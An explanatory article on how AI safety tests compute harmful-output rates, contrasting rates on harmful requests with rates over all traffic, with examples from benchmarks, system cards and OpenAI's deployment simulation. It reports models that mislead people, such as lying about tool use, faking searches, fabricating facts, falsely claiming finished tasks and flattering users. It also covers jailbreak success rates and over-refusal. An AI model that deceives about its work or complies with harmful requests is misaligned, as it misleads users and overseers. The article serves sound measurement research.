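# Conditional and unconditional rates of harmful output in AI safety measurement

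## What is the difference between the two rates?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that their developers' rules forbid, such as working instructions for a weapon or a script for defrauding someone. Developers and outside researchers compare models by how often this happens, and there are two common ways to calculate the rate. A conditional rate is the harmful share of a model's responses to requests that show harmful intent. An unconditional rate is the harmful share of its responses to everything users send, most of which is about everyday subjects such as homework, code or cooking.

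The two rates can differ by a factor of 100 or more for the same model. A model that responds harmfully to 4% of harmful requests (the conditional rate) may do so in only 0.04% of all its responses (the unconditional rate). Both numbers are correct, but under some conditions, which of two models appears safer depends on the rate used.

### Terms

A *harmful output* is a model response that a named judge counts as harmful under a stated policy, which lists what the model must not produce. The *judge* is sometimes a person but more often another language model that reads the response and returns a label or a score. A rate means little without both the policy and the judge, because changing the judge can change the rate several-fold for the same responses. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, a study of AI assistants that help users manipulate people close to them, had four models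 judge their conversations. The average share judged harmful was 9% under one judge, 35% and 41% under two others, and 50% under the fourth. (Three of the judges were also models being tested and skipped their own outputs, so the sets differ slightly.) The fourth was probably a bad judge, because it also scored conversations as more harmful after a filter had put refusals into them. Without it, the highest rate is still more than four times the lowest.

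A *harmful request* is one whose text and context show an intent to cause harm. Any other request is a *benign request*, even if the response is harmful. For example, someone who asks for help with a diet and gets dangerous advice has made a benign request.

Four quantities follow:

- **h**, the conditional rate: the share of responses to harmful requests that are harmful outputs.
- **b**, the benign-request rate: the share of responses to benign requests that are harmful outputs.
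- **q**, the harmful share: the fraction of all requests that come with harmful intent.
- **u**, the unconditional rate: the share of all responses in a given deployment's traffic that are harmful outputs.

The best-known version of h is the *attack success rate*, the fraction of attempts to elicit harmful output that a judge counts as successful. As defined above, h is a share of responses, which can be much lower than the share of requests that ever produce a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful queries and counted a response as harmful when the judge's score reached 0.75. With one response per query, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. With 10,000 responses per query, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The second figure describes what a very persistent attacker can get, so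 it should not be used as h in calculations about ordinary traffic.

The rate of "over-refusal" is also easy to confuse with b, because both measure failures on benign requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates in safety tests of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, meaning that the models seldom refused to respond to benign prompts. These rates count only refusals, so a model that never refused a benign request could still have a high b if some of its answers were harmful.

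### The formula

Take N requests, each with one response. Of these, q·N are harmful requests, and they yield h·q·N harmful outputs. The other (1 − q)·N are benign requests, and they yield b·(1 − q)·N harmful outputs. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

**u = q·h + (1 − q)·b**

The first term, q·h, is what people with harmful intent contribute to the overall rate, and the second, (1 − q)·b, is what everyone else contributes. This makes u an average of h and b, weighted by how common each kind of request is. It always lies between them, and it is much closer to b when harmful requests are rare.

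Some illustrative numbers help. Let q be 0.5%, h be 4% and b be 0.02%, and take 100,000 requests.

| | Requests | Rate of harmful output | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 4% (h) | 20 |
| Benign requests | 99,500 | 0.02% (b) | 19.9 |
| All requests | 100,000 | 0.04% (u) | 39.9 |

So u is about 40 per 100,000 responses, and about half of the harmful outputs come from benign requests. A harmful request is 200 times as likely as a benign one to produce a harmful output, but there are 199 benign requests for each harmful one. If the developer halves h through better training, u falls by a quarter, from 40 to 30. If the developer reduces h to zero, 20 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses remain.

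If b is zero, the second term disappears and u = q·h. Whatever the value of q, halving h then halves u, and the model with the lower h has the lower u, so h is all one needs to know about a model. Anyone who treats h as the whole of safety assumes that b is zero, or at least that the second term is small compared with the first. For the second term to be small, b must be small compared with q·h, not just with h. In the example, b is 0.02% and h is 4%, but q·h is also 0.02%.

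The assumption is seldom stated. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do state it in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, where they model a mixed stream of prompts and assume that the judge never flags a response to a benign one. More often the assumption is implicit in a formula. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend adjusting their results for real use by multiplying the share of a category's test prompts that a model fails to refuse by that category's prevalence in real conversations. This product is equivalent to q·h. It is better than reporting h alone because it includes q, but it has no term for benign requests.

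Medicine has long distinguished two similar rates. The case fatality rate of a disease is the share of diagnosed patients who die of it, while its population mortality rate is the share of the whole population who die of it over a given period. Rabies kills nearly every unvaccinated person who develops it, but its population mortality rate is low where few people catch it. The comparison is imperfect because a model can produce a harmful output without a harmful request, whereas nobody dies of rabies without having it.

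### Dilution inside a benchmark

A test set can average the two kinds of request together, just as real traffic does, and the one that Tan and colleagues built shows the arithmetic clearly. It holds 1,000 scripted conversations, each with five user turns. In 500 of them, the user is an attacker who wants help manipulating someone, for example by making a request for money feel emotionally reasonable. In the other 500, the user is a potential victim who wants help recognising pressure or setting a boundary. The harmful share of requests is therefore 50% by design. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each conversation as a whole, and a harmful-assistance score of at least 2 counts as harmful.

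On average, eight models with no added defence gave harmful help in 78.9% of the attacker conversations, but the rate over all 1,000 conversations was 41.4%. The overall rate is about half as high because half the conversations had no attacker, not because the models were safer. Putting both figures into the formula with q = 0.5 gives a harmful rate of about 4% in the victim conversations. If the benchmark had contained 100 attacker conversations and 900 victim conversations, the same behaviour would have produced an overall rate of about 11%.

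The 4% difference is an average over eight models that vary widely. The difference is practically zero for five of them, about 6% for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 9% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 16% for Gemma-4-26B. These gaps are large enough that the two rates rank DeepSeek-v4-pro and Qwen2.5-14B in opposite orders.

Tan and colleagues propose a filter, also called HRGuard, and their results with it switched on show what setting b to zero can miss. With both of the filter's checks active, the judge found no harmful help in any of the 4,000 attacker conversations across the eight models. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that nothing was left to fix, but the overall rate was still 2.2%. All of the remaining harmful help came from the victim side, where the filter is designed not to intervene.

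The victim-side figure is a less certain measure of real harm. Two human annotators labelled 160 of the outputs. They and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, mostly agreed about which outputs were harmless, but rarely agreed that an output was harmful. Some of the 4% may therefore be the judge's mistakes. An error of a few percentage points would hardly change h, which is 79%, but could account for all of b, which is 4%.

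### Sorting requests by intent

The formula requires every request to be sorted into one of two groups. This is easy in a scripted benchmark, because the script specifies who is an attacker. Tan and colleagues passed that label to their filter. When they withheld it and let the filter act on everyone, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of the victim conversations with one model and 5.2% with another. Real users have no such labels, so whoever computes h or b has to infer their intent from what they typed.

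In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a model to classify about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts on safety-related topics by intent. The model read each prompt without the response and labelled it benign, malicious, or "dual-use", meaning that the request seems legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. They call intent "relatively subjective" and say that their classifier leaned towards calling prompts malicious. A prompt can give little evidence of the sender's intent. For example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, and neither shows whether the sender runs firework displays. Yuan and colleagues class the first, which reads like an engineering exercise, as dual-use and the second, which is a little blunter, as malicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full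 and refused the second.

By the definitions above, a dual-use request counts as benign because its text shows no intent to harm. Another researcher could reasonably count it as harmful, which would change q, h and b. Suppose that 500 of the 99,500 benign requests in the worked example are ambiguous, and that they account for 10 of the 20 harmful outputs from benign requests. A stricter classifier that counts them as harmful raises q from 0.5% to 1%, lowers h from 4% to 3% and halves b. The model's behavior is the same, and u is still 40 per 100,000. Two laboratories with different classifiers could therefore report different values of h for the same model on the same traffic, and both be right by their own definitions.

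This advantage of u is only partial, because under some policies, whether a response counts as harmful depends on the user's intent. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model may give a broad overview of a criminal tactic to someone who asks about it neutrally, but should decline if the user has said they plan to do harm. A judge applying that policy has to assess the user's intent before it can label the response.

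Finer classes help only up to a point, because the intent visible in text is a matter of degree. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer for a user, scores how benign each instruction is from 0 to 100. A direct command to do harm gets 0, and an instruction whose safe reading is the most natural one gets 100. The study aims for 80, where a safe reading and a harmful one are both plausible. Researchers have to choose where on such a scale to separate harmful instructions from benign ones.

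Writing prompts to order does not remove the difficulty either. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays fixed and the apparent intent varies from benign through dual-use to malicious. The model that wrote the prompts often made the dual-use versions too malicious or too innocent, so a second model had to check them and send faulty ones back for revision. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had comparable average safety across the three versions, but the average concealed that GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of the same task.

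Some requests pair a harmless instruction with harmful material. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) combined nine harmless tasks with 1,357 pieces of harmful text, for a total of 12,213 requests per model. A moderator who needs a summary of an extremist leaflet would send the same request as an extremist who wants a shorter leaflet. Under the definitions above, both requests are benign, and any harmful output they produce counts toward b.

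### The deployment behind u

The rate u is "unconditional" only in the sense that nobody has selected the requests for harmful intent. It still depends on who uses the model and for what. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of this kind measured at OpenAI, one for each type of misbehaviour. For example, GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 sampled responses. The sample came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), the coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. The paper therefore describes its forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

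The formula shows how much the mix of users can affect the unconditional rate. If the model from the worked example, with h at 4% and b at 0.02%, is used in a service where 5% of requests are harmful, its unconditional rate rises from 40 to about 219 per 100,000, and harmful requests account for more than nine-tenths of the harmful outputs. In an office tool where only 0.05% of requests are harmful, the rate is about 22 per 100,000, and benign requests account for about nine-tenths of the harmful outputs.

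The dependence is stronger than this suggests, because h and b would also differ between the two services. Office workers and teenagers on a companionship app both send mostly benign requests, but the requests are very different, and a model may handle the office workers' requests well and the teenagers' badly. Likewise, h is the rate on the harmful requests that people in a given deployment actually send, which may be cruder or cleverer than those in a test set. Since u is a share, it can stay constant while traffic and the number of harmful outputs both grow.

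## Why do most safety tests count only harmful requests?

A test with only harmful requests measures h but not b, so it cannot give the unconditional rate. Many testers use such tests anyway, mostly for practical reasons.

### How a test produces a conditional rate

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests about subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes a version of it. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from another Stanford group, lists 81 models' results on that version.

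1. **Choose the requests.** HELM Safety uses 400, all of them harmful, and sends the same 400 to every model.
2. **Generate the responses.** Each model receives each request directly, with no attempt to disguise it, and answers once. With 81 models, that makes 32,400 responses.
3. **Judge them.** A classifier labels each response safe or unsafe.
4. **Average.** The number of unsafe responses divided by 400 is the model's h on this test. A single response moves it by a quarter of a percentage point.

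The choices made at each step can change the result. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses a different classifier as the judge, so a model's "HarmBench score" can refer to at least two quantities. The averaging step gives every request the same weight, whether it concerns misinformation or a chemical weapon.

### The case for leaving benign requests out

The main reason is that testers need far fewer samples to measure the rate of harmful output when they send only harmful requests. In the earlier worked example, h was 4% and u was 0.04%. A tester who sends that model 400 harmful requests can expect 16 harmful outputs, enough to place h between about 2.5% and 6.4%. A tester who draws 400 responses at random from its traffic will probably find none, and would need about 40,000 to expect 16.

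Comparing two versions of a model takes even more data. Suppose new training halves h from 4% to 2% without changing b, so u falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 1,140 harmful requests per version, or about 550,000 responses per version from ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions a similar difficulty with emotional dependence on chatbots, which is hard to measure partly because it is very important but seems rare.

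A fixed set of requests also makes models easier to compare. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and tests it and 12 other open-weight models on the same conversations. The share of harmful requests about biological weapons that a model refused or redirected ranged from 24% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87% for Muse Glimmer. Because every model received the same requests, this gap cannot be due to differences in users, as it could be if each developer had reported a rate from its own traffic.

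Many testers have no traffic to sample. A new model has no users before its release, outside researchers rarely see a company's conversations, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. These testers can still measure h with a set of harmful requests, because h does not depend on the harmful share q. But a fixed test cannot detect a change in what users ask for.

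The remaining reason is severity. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the example of a terrorist group that uses a model to help synthesise chemical weapons. Suppose one request in ten million is for that kind of help. A model that always gives it and a model that never does would differ in u by 0.01 per 100,000 responses, too little to notice next to a total of 40. Yet at a billion responses a day, the first model would help 100 times a day. When a single success could be catastrophic, it makes sense to measure how the model responds to such requests, regardless of how often they come.

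This argument is strong for weapons but much weaker for insults or fraudulent emails, where the damage depends mostly on the number of incidents. Even for weapons, the average h may be the wrong figure, because a determined person can ask many times. Apart from severity, all of these reasons concern ease of measurement, so they would hold just as well if benign requests caused most of the harm.

### What an attack success rate estimates

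In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They start with clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, the trial's researchers use those percentages to estimate survival rates in a wider population. Similarly, an attack success rate from 400 requests describes only those requests, but the claim that one model is safer than another concerns a much larger set of possible attempts.

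To define that larger set, a tester has to specify three things:

- a **distribution of goals**: which harmful requests are of interest, and how common each kind is among them;
- a **success criterion**: what makes a response harmful, given the request;
- the **conditions**: the constraints, resources and information that the person making the attempts has.

The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal, since one success in 50 attempts may or may not count as a success overall. Together these define a "true" rate, which the attack success rate estimates. The judge likewise only approximates the success criterion.

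Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two true rates are worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its true rate.

Published work sometimes fails on coherence. In one study, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method of getting round a model's refusals and 31% for an older method. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response to each. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the difference in counting could account for much of the gap.

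The conditions of a test can matter as much as what it counts. Reflection tested models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, the researchers placed each model at a fixed point in a task where the next step would be harmful, and neither Inkling 1T nor DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ever took that step. In another, a simulated user began with a legitimate task and then pressed for something harmful over as many as 15 turns. Inkling 1T's rate of harmful compliance in this second test was 37.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's was 4.4%. Both tests condition on harmful requests, but a reader who saw only the fixed-point results would think the two models were equally safe.

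### "Harmful" requests that are not harmful

A safety test can be invalid because its requests do not match the distribution of goals it is meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Even without any attack, the tested models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and the rate reached 80% or more in some categories, such as adult content.

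Either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts. One of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that no reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering these. They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported their highest attack success rate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in this category.

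Some of those prompts are benign requests with harmless answers, so a rate that includes them is not h. The error also penalises models for answering them. A model that answered only the two clearly permissible political prompts would score 20% on the category without producing any harmful output.

### How the judge's errors enter the rate

Validity can also fail at the judge. Let α be the true rate, TPR (true positive rate) the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. When every request gets one response, the expected measured rate is

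**TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)**

This is a weighted average, like the formula for u. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show that a judge can produce different measured rates for two equally safe models. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly but makes different errors on each. It flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones from one model, and 90% and 30% from the other. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%. Something similar happened in practice with Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Two judges often labeled one type of its safe responses as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

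The formula also shows that a judge good enough for measuring h may be useless for measuring u, which is another reason to test with harmful requests. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the true rate is 4%, the measured rate is about 4.6%, which is tolerable. If the true rate is 0.04%, as in the traffic of the worked example, the measured rate is about 1.04%, or 26 times the true rate, and only about one flagged response in 29 is harmful.

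### What the benchmarks have in common

A review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues suggests how standard this kind of test has become. In 166 (79%), the main or only result is a binary proportion, such as the share of responses that are harmful or the share of attacks that succeed. In 170 (81%), the designers defined all the risks and fixed the prompts or triggers in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new examples of risks that are already understood. Five cover problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treat as safety problems, and two are designed to find unforeseen failures.

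The 81% figure matters because a designer who lists harms in advance and writes prompts to elicit them will naturally write the request of someone who wants the harm. Writing an innocent question in advance that a model will answer dangerously is much harder, because the designer has to guess where the model will go wrong. Still, neither percentage counts the benchmarks that contain only harmful requests. A predefined test can consist of ordinary sentences, as many bias tests do.

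The review also weakens the argument from severity. If misuse matters because some of it would be catastrophic, we would expect tests to record how bad each harmful output is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in just 14 of those. The 174 benchmarks without severity levels can count a crude insult and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state their blind spots.

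### What developers publish

Developers report the same kind of figure in their system cards, though they define the denominator in different ways.

xAI has one of the narrowest. For Grok 4, it wrote queries that show clear intent to commit a range of crimes and translated them into several languages, for a total of thousands. Another model judged whether Grok had refused, and the published figure is the share of queries that it answered. That share was 0.00 for both versions of Grok 4, and it was at most 0.01 when xAI added prompts designed to get round the safeguards.

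Grok 4's rate of 0.00, rounded to two decimals, means that it answered fewer than 0.5% of the test queries, but such queries make up only part of a service's traffic. If 0.5% of a service's requests are harmful, they would lead to at most 2.5 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses, compared with the 20 from benign requests in the worked example. The test also closely follows xAI's policy, which instructs Grok to decline queries that show clear intent to cause severe harm. The test consists of queries that show clear intent, so it leaves out dual-use requests.

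Anthropic publishes separate figures for harmless responses and over-refusal. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests and that its rate of harmless responses in single-turn tests was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. A summary of the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, uses "violative" requests, those that break Anthropic's rules, as the denominator and reports that 97.84% of responses to them were harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.4 percentage points higher. Mythos Preview's rate of harmful output was therefore about 2.2%, nearly three times Opus 4.6's rate of about 0.8%.

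The Mythos Preview card also added a category for illegal and controlled substances. An overall rate that includes this category covers a different distribution of goals from a rate in an earlier card without it, so comparing the two fails the test of conceptual coherence. The change was not trivial, since this category accounts for most of Opus 5.5's decline.

Anthropic separated malicious requests from dual-use and benign ones when it tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with the most dual-use and benign security tasks but also refused the fewest malicious requests. A single average over all the tasks would have combined the improvement in helpfulness with the decline in refusals of malicious requests.

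### Beam's four classes

Reflection published a more detailed breakdown for Beam in November 2026. Its test suite covers 15 categories of harm, from biological weapons to privacy violations, and people wrote all of the conversations. Annotators sorted every request into one of four classes:

- **C1**, clearly harmless;
- **C2**, a grey area, but harmless;
- **C3**, harmful, with ambiguous intent or a framing that seems benign;
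- **C4**, clearly harmful.

Each category of harm has 15 single-turn prompts per class and 40 longer conversations that each contain at least one harmful request. Reflection ran every conversation three times per model. For C3 and C4, a response passes if the model refuses or "pivots", meaning it helps with something else, such as prevention. For C1 and C2, a response passes if the model answers or asks for clarification.

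Beam refused or pivoted on 94.7% of the C4 requests, whose harmful purpose was plain, and 83.4% of the C3 requests, whose harmful purpose was less obvious. Its failure rate was therefore about three times as high on C3 requests (16.6%) as on C4 requests (5.3%). The combined failure rate of 11.1% depends on how many requests of each class Reflection chose to include. A suite of only C4 requests would have roughly halved that rate for the same model.

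These failure rates probably overstate h, because an answer that leaves out the dangerous details still counts as a failure, as Reflection points out, and so does a clarifying question. The judge also adds some uncertainty. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.5% of a sample of 600 responses, and its 8.5% disagreement rate is higher than the failure rate on C4.

The suite includes harmless requests but uses them only to test for over-refusal, so it does not measure b. Beam complied with 81.5% of them, but the results don't show how many of those answers were harmful.

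The same applies to a much larger sample that Reflection used as a proxy for real traffic. Reflection took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that Beam answered 94.7% of them, refused 2.3% and pivoted on 1.1%. Reflection could have estimated u from the responses, at least for WildChat's users, but its judge classified only whether the model had refused.

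### Requests chosen because earlier models failed

OpenAI's main published test selects its requests differently. The company used to rely on a standard set of requests for forbidden content, but by the time of GPT-5 its models handled the set almost perfectly. OpenAI concluded that the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes. AIMS also marks HarmBench as saturated. Once models refuse nearly every direct request for something harmful, even a test made up only of such requests yields too few failures. The statistical argument for conditioning is then a reason to select requests even more narrowly.

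OpenAI's replacement is a set called Production Benchmarks, also labeled Challenging Prompts. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the conversations represent difficult examples from production data, and OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Many of them run over several turns. A model judges whether each output breaks the relevant policy, and the published score is the share of outputs that comply. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

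The warning is needed because the error rates look alarming. GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy in 4.3% of conversations about non-violent crime, 17.3% about hate and 29.7% about gore. These figures also exclude the effect of the additional safeguards that ChatGPT applies to what users see.

Every figure in the table below is a failure rate on a safety test, but rows with different denominators are not directly comparable.

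| Model | Responses in the denominator | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | To queries with clear criminal intent | Any answer | 0.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | To requests that break Anthropic's rules | A response that is not harmless | 2.2% |
| Beam, C4 | To clearly harmful requests | Anything except a refusal or pivot | 5.3% |
| Beam, C3 | To harmful requests with unclear intent or a benign framing | Anything except a refusal or pivot | 16.6% |
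| GPT-5.5 Instant, hate | To difficult conversations selected around past failures | Output that breaks the policy | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, gore | To difficult conversations selected around past failures | Output that breaks the policy | 29.7% |

The first four rows condition on intent, and the two for GPT-5.5 Instant condition on past failure. Intent depends, at least in principle, only on the request, while past failure also depends on the models that previously handled it. A request can meet one condition without meeting the other. A model may refuse a blunt request for a bomb recipe every time, so the request shows harmful intent but no past failure. A distressed person's request for comfort is benign, but if a model responds by encouraging self-harm, the conversation would be a natural candidate for a set built from failures. An error rate on Challenging Prompts is therefore neither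 h nor u, and substituting it for h in the formula would give a meaningless answer.

Unlike selecting for intent, selecting for failure can bring in benign requests that went wrong. But it ties the test to particular models. Suppose two models each produce a harmful output for one request in 1,000, but for different requests. The first model will do very badly on a set built from its own failures, and the second will look almost perfect, although their unconditional rates are equal. A new model can therefore appear to improve on an old one simply by making different mistakes. New models do not always appear to improve, however. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than the older GPT-5.1 Instant on hate, gore and sexual content.

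Because each model faces the same conversations, OpenAI can use a paired statistical test, which uses only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the declines on gore and adult sexual content were statistically significant, but the decline on hate, from 0.904 to 0.827, was not. So even on a set designed to produce many failures, a difference of nearly eight percentage points can be statistically insignificant. Statistical significance also doesn't show that a change matters. For one of the GPT-5 models, OpenAI found a significant decline on sexually exploitative content, but its researchers read the outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity.

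OpenAI also selects some plainly benign test requests based on past failures. One of its bias tests has more than 600 prompts in which users give their names and then ask for something ordinary, such as a fairytale. OpenAI picked prompts that had produced a high rate of bias in an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, and meant them to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic. It divides the result by ten before publishing it, which gives 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. These benign requests are as carefully selected as the requests in HarmBench.

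OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in GPT-5's main chat model. It used both selected conversations that could elicit a bad response and a random sample of real responses. On the selected conversations, the average sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In the random sample, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The two methods gave similar estimates of the improvement, but the system card does not give the prevalence itself, so readers cannot tell how common sycophantic responses remained.

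## How is a rate over all traffic measured?

To measure an unconditional rate, a developer needs a random sample of the responses its model gives to users and a judge to label them. Social media companies have measured an equivalent rate for years.

### The precedent in content moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* reports the equivalent for YouTube, the *Violative View Rate*, every quarter. Both companies estimate this share by taking a sample of views and having reviewers label whether the posts or videos viewed break the rules.

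Social media platforms sample views instead of posts because a post causes harm when people see it. Facebook points out that a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. The sample also includes material that no user reported and no filter caught, which a count of removed posts would miss. A chatbot's response usually has one reader, so sampling responses is much the same as sampling views.

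According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 500. Two quarters earlier, the share was 0.15–0.16%. Meta attributes the increase to real-world events.

Such a rate can also change when neither the content nor the audience has changed. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, apparently because Meta had changed how it trains reviewers and organises their work. YouTube tightened its policy on gambling content in early 2025, and its Violative View Rate rose slightly. YouTube's published confidence interval for the rate covers sampling error but not reviewers' mistakes. The rate excludes spam and livestreams.

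Pinterest now uses a language model to judge whether sampled content violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has estimated prevalence daily for over a year at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The paper also reports that prevalence is only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports. Some users don't report content they searched for, and the same is probably true of chatbot users, since someone who asks for a phishing email and gets one has no reason to report it.

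### Simulating a release

A developer can measure a released model in the same way, but by then users have already received the harmful outputs. Deployment simulation estimates the rates before release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message (the *prefix*) and discard the rest.
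2. Have the new model respond to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the judge's instructions for each, and have the judge label the responses. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same judge and instructions on a sample of the new model's real conversations, and compare the results with the forecasts.

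This procedure estimates u directly. Harmful and benign requests enter the sample in the proportions in which users send them, so the developer doesn't need to know q or sort requests by intent. The main assumption is that the new model's users will send much the same messages as the old model's users did. The new model writes only one response per conversation, so the simulation doesn't capture anything that would build up over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but the extra turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

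They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded Temporary Chats and OpenAI employees' conversations, as well as the Enterprise, API, Codex and file-attachment traffic mentioned earlier. People with something to hide may prefer Temporary Chats, in which case the sample would understate the harmful share of ChatGPT's traffic.

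The judge, a GPT-5 model, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates the judge later found in real traffic. It also gives GPT-5.2's rates, which amount to a forecast of no change. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

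| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, realized | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues made 60 such comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three models. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and realized rates was 0.91. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 2 instead of 4 is the same size of error as predicting 100 instead of 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5.

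The correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's realized rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, and any forecast that predicts far higher rates for fabricated facts than for extremism will correlate well with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and realized rates is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

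A more demanding test is whether the simulation beats a forecast of no change. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that it would, but the results did not support this. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends heavily on the most common behaviours. The simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average by more than the whole gap between the two forecasts, and its good forecast for lying about tools improved it by nearly as much. The simulation had the better average, though not significantly, until the researchers corrected a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts.

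A forecast that rates will stay the same is hard to beat when they change little. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in eight. It also predicted the direction of such changes better than Challenging Prompts did. Developers most need a forecast for these categories, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

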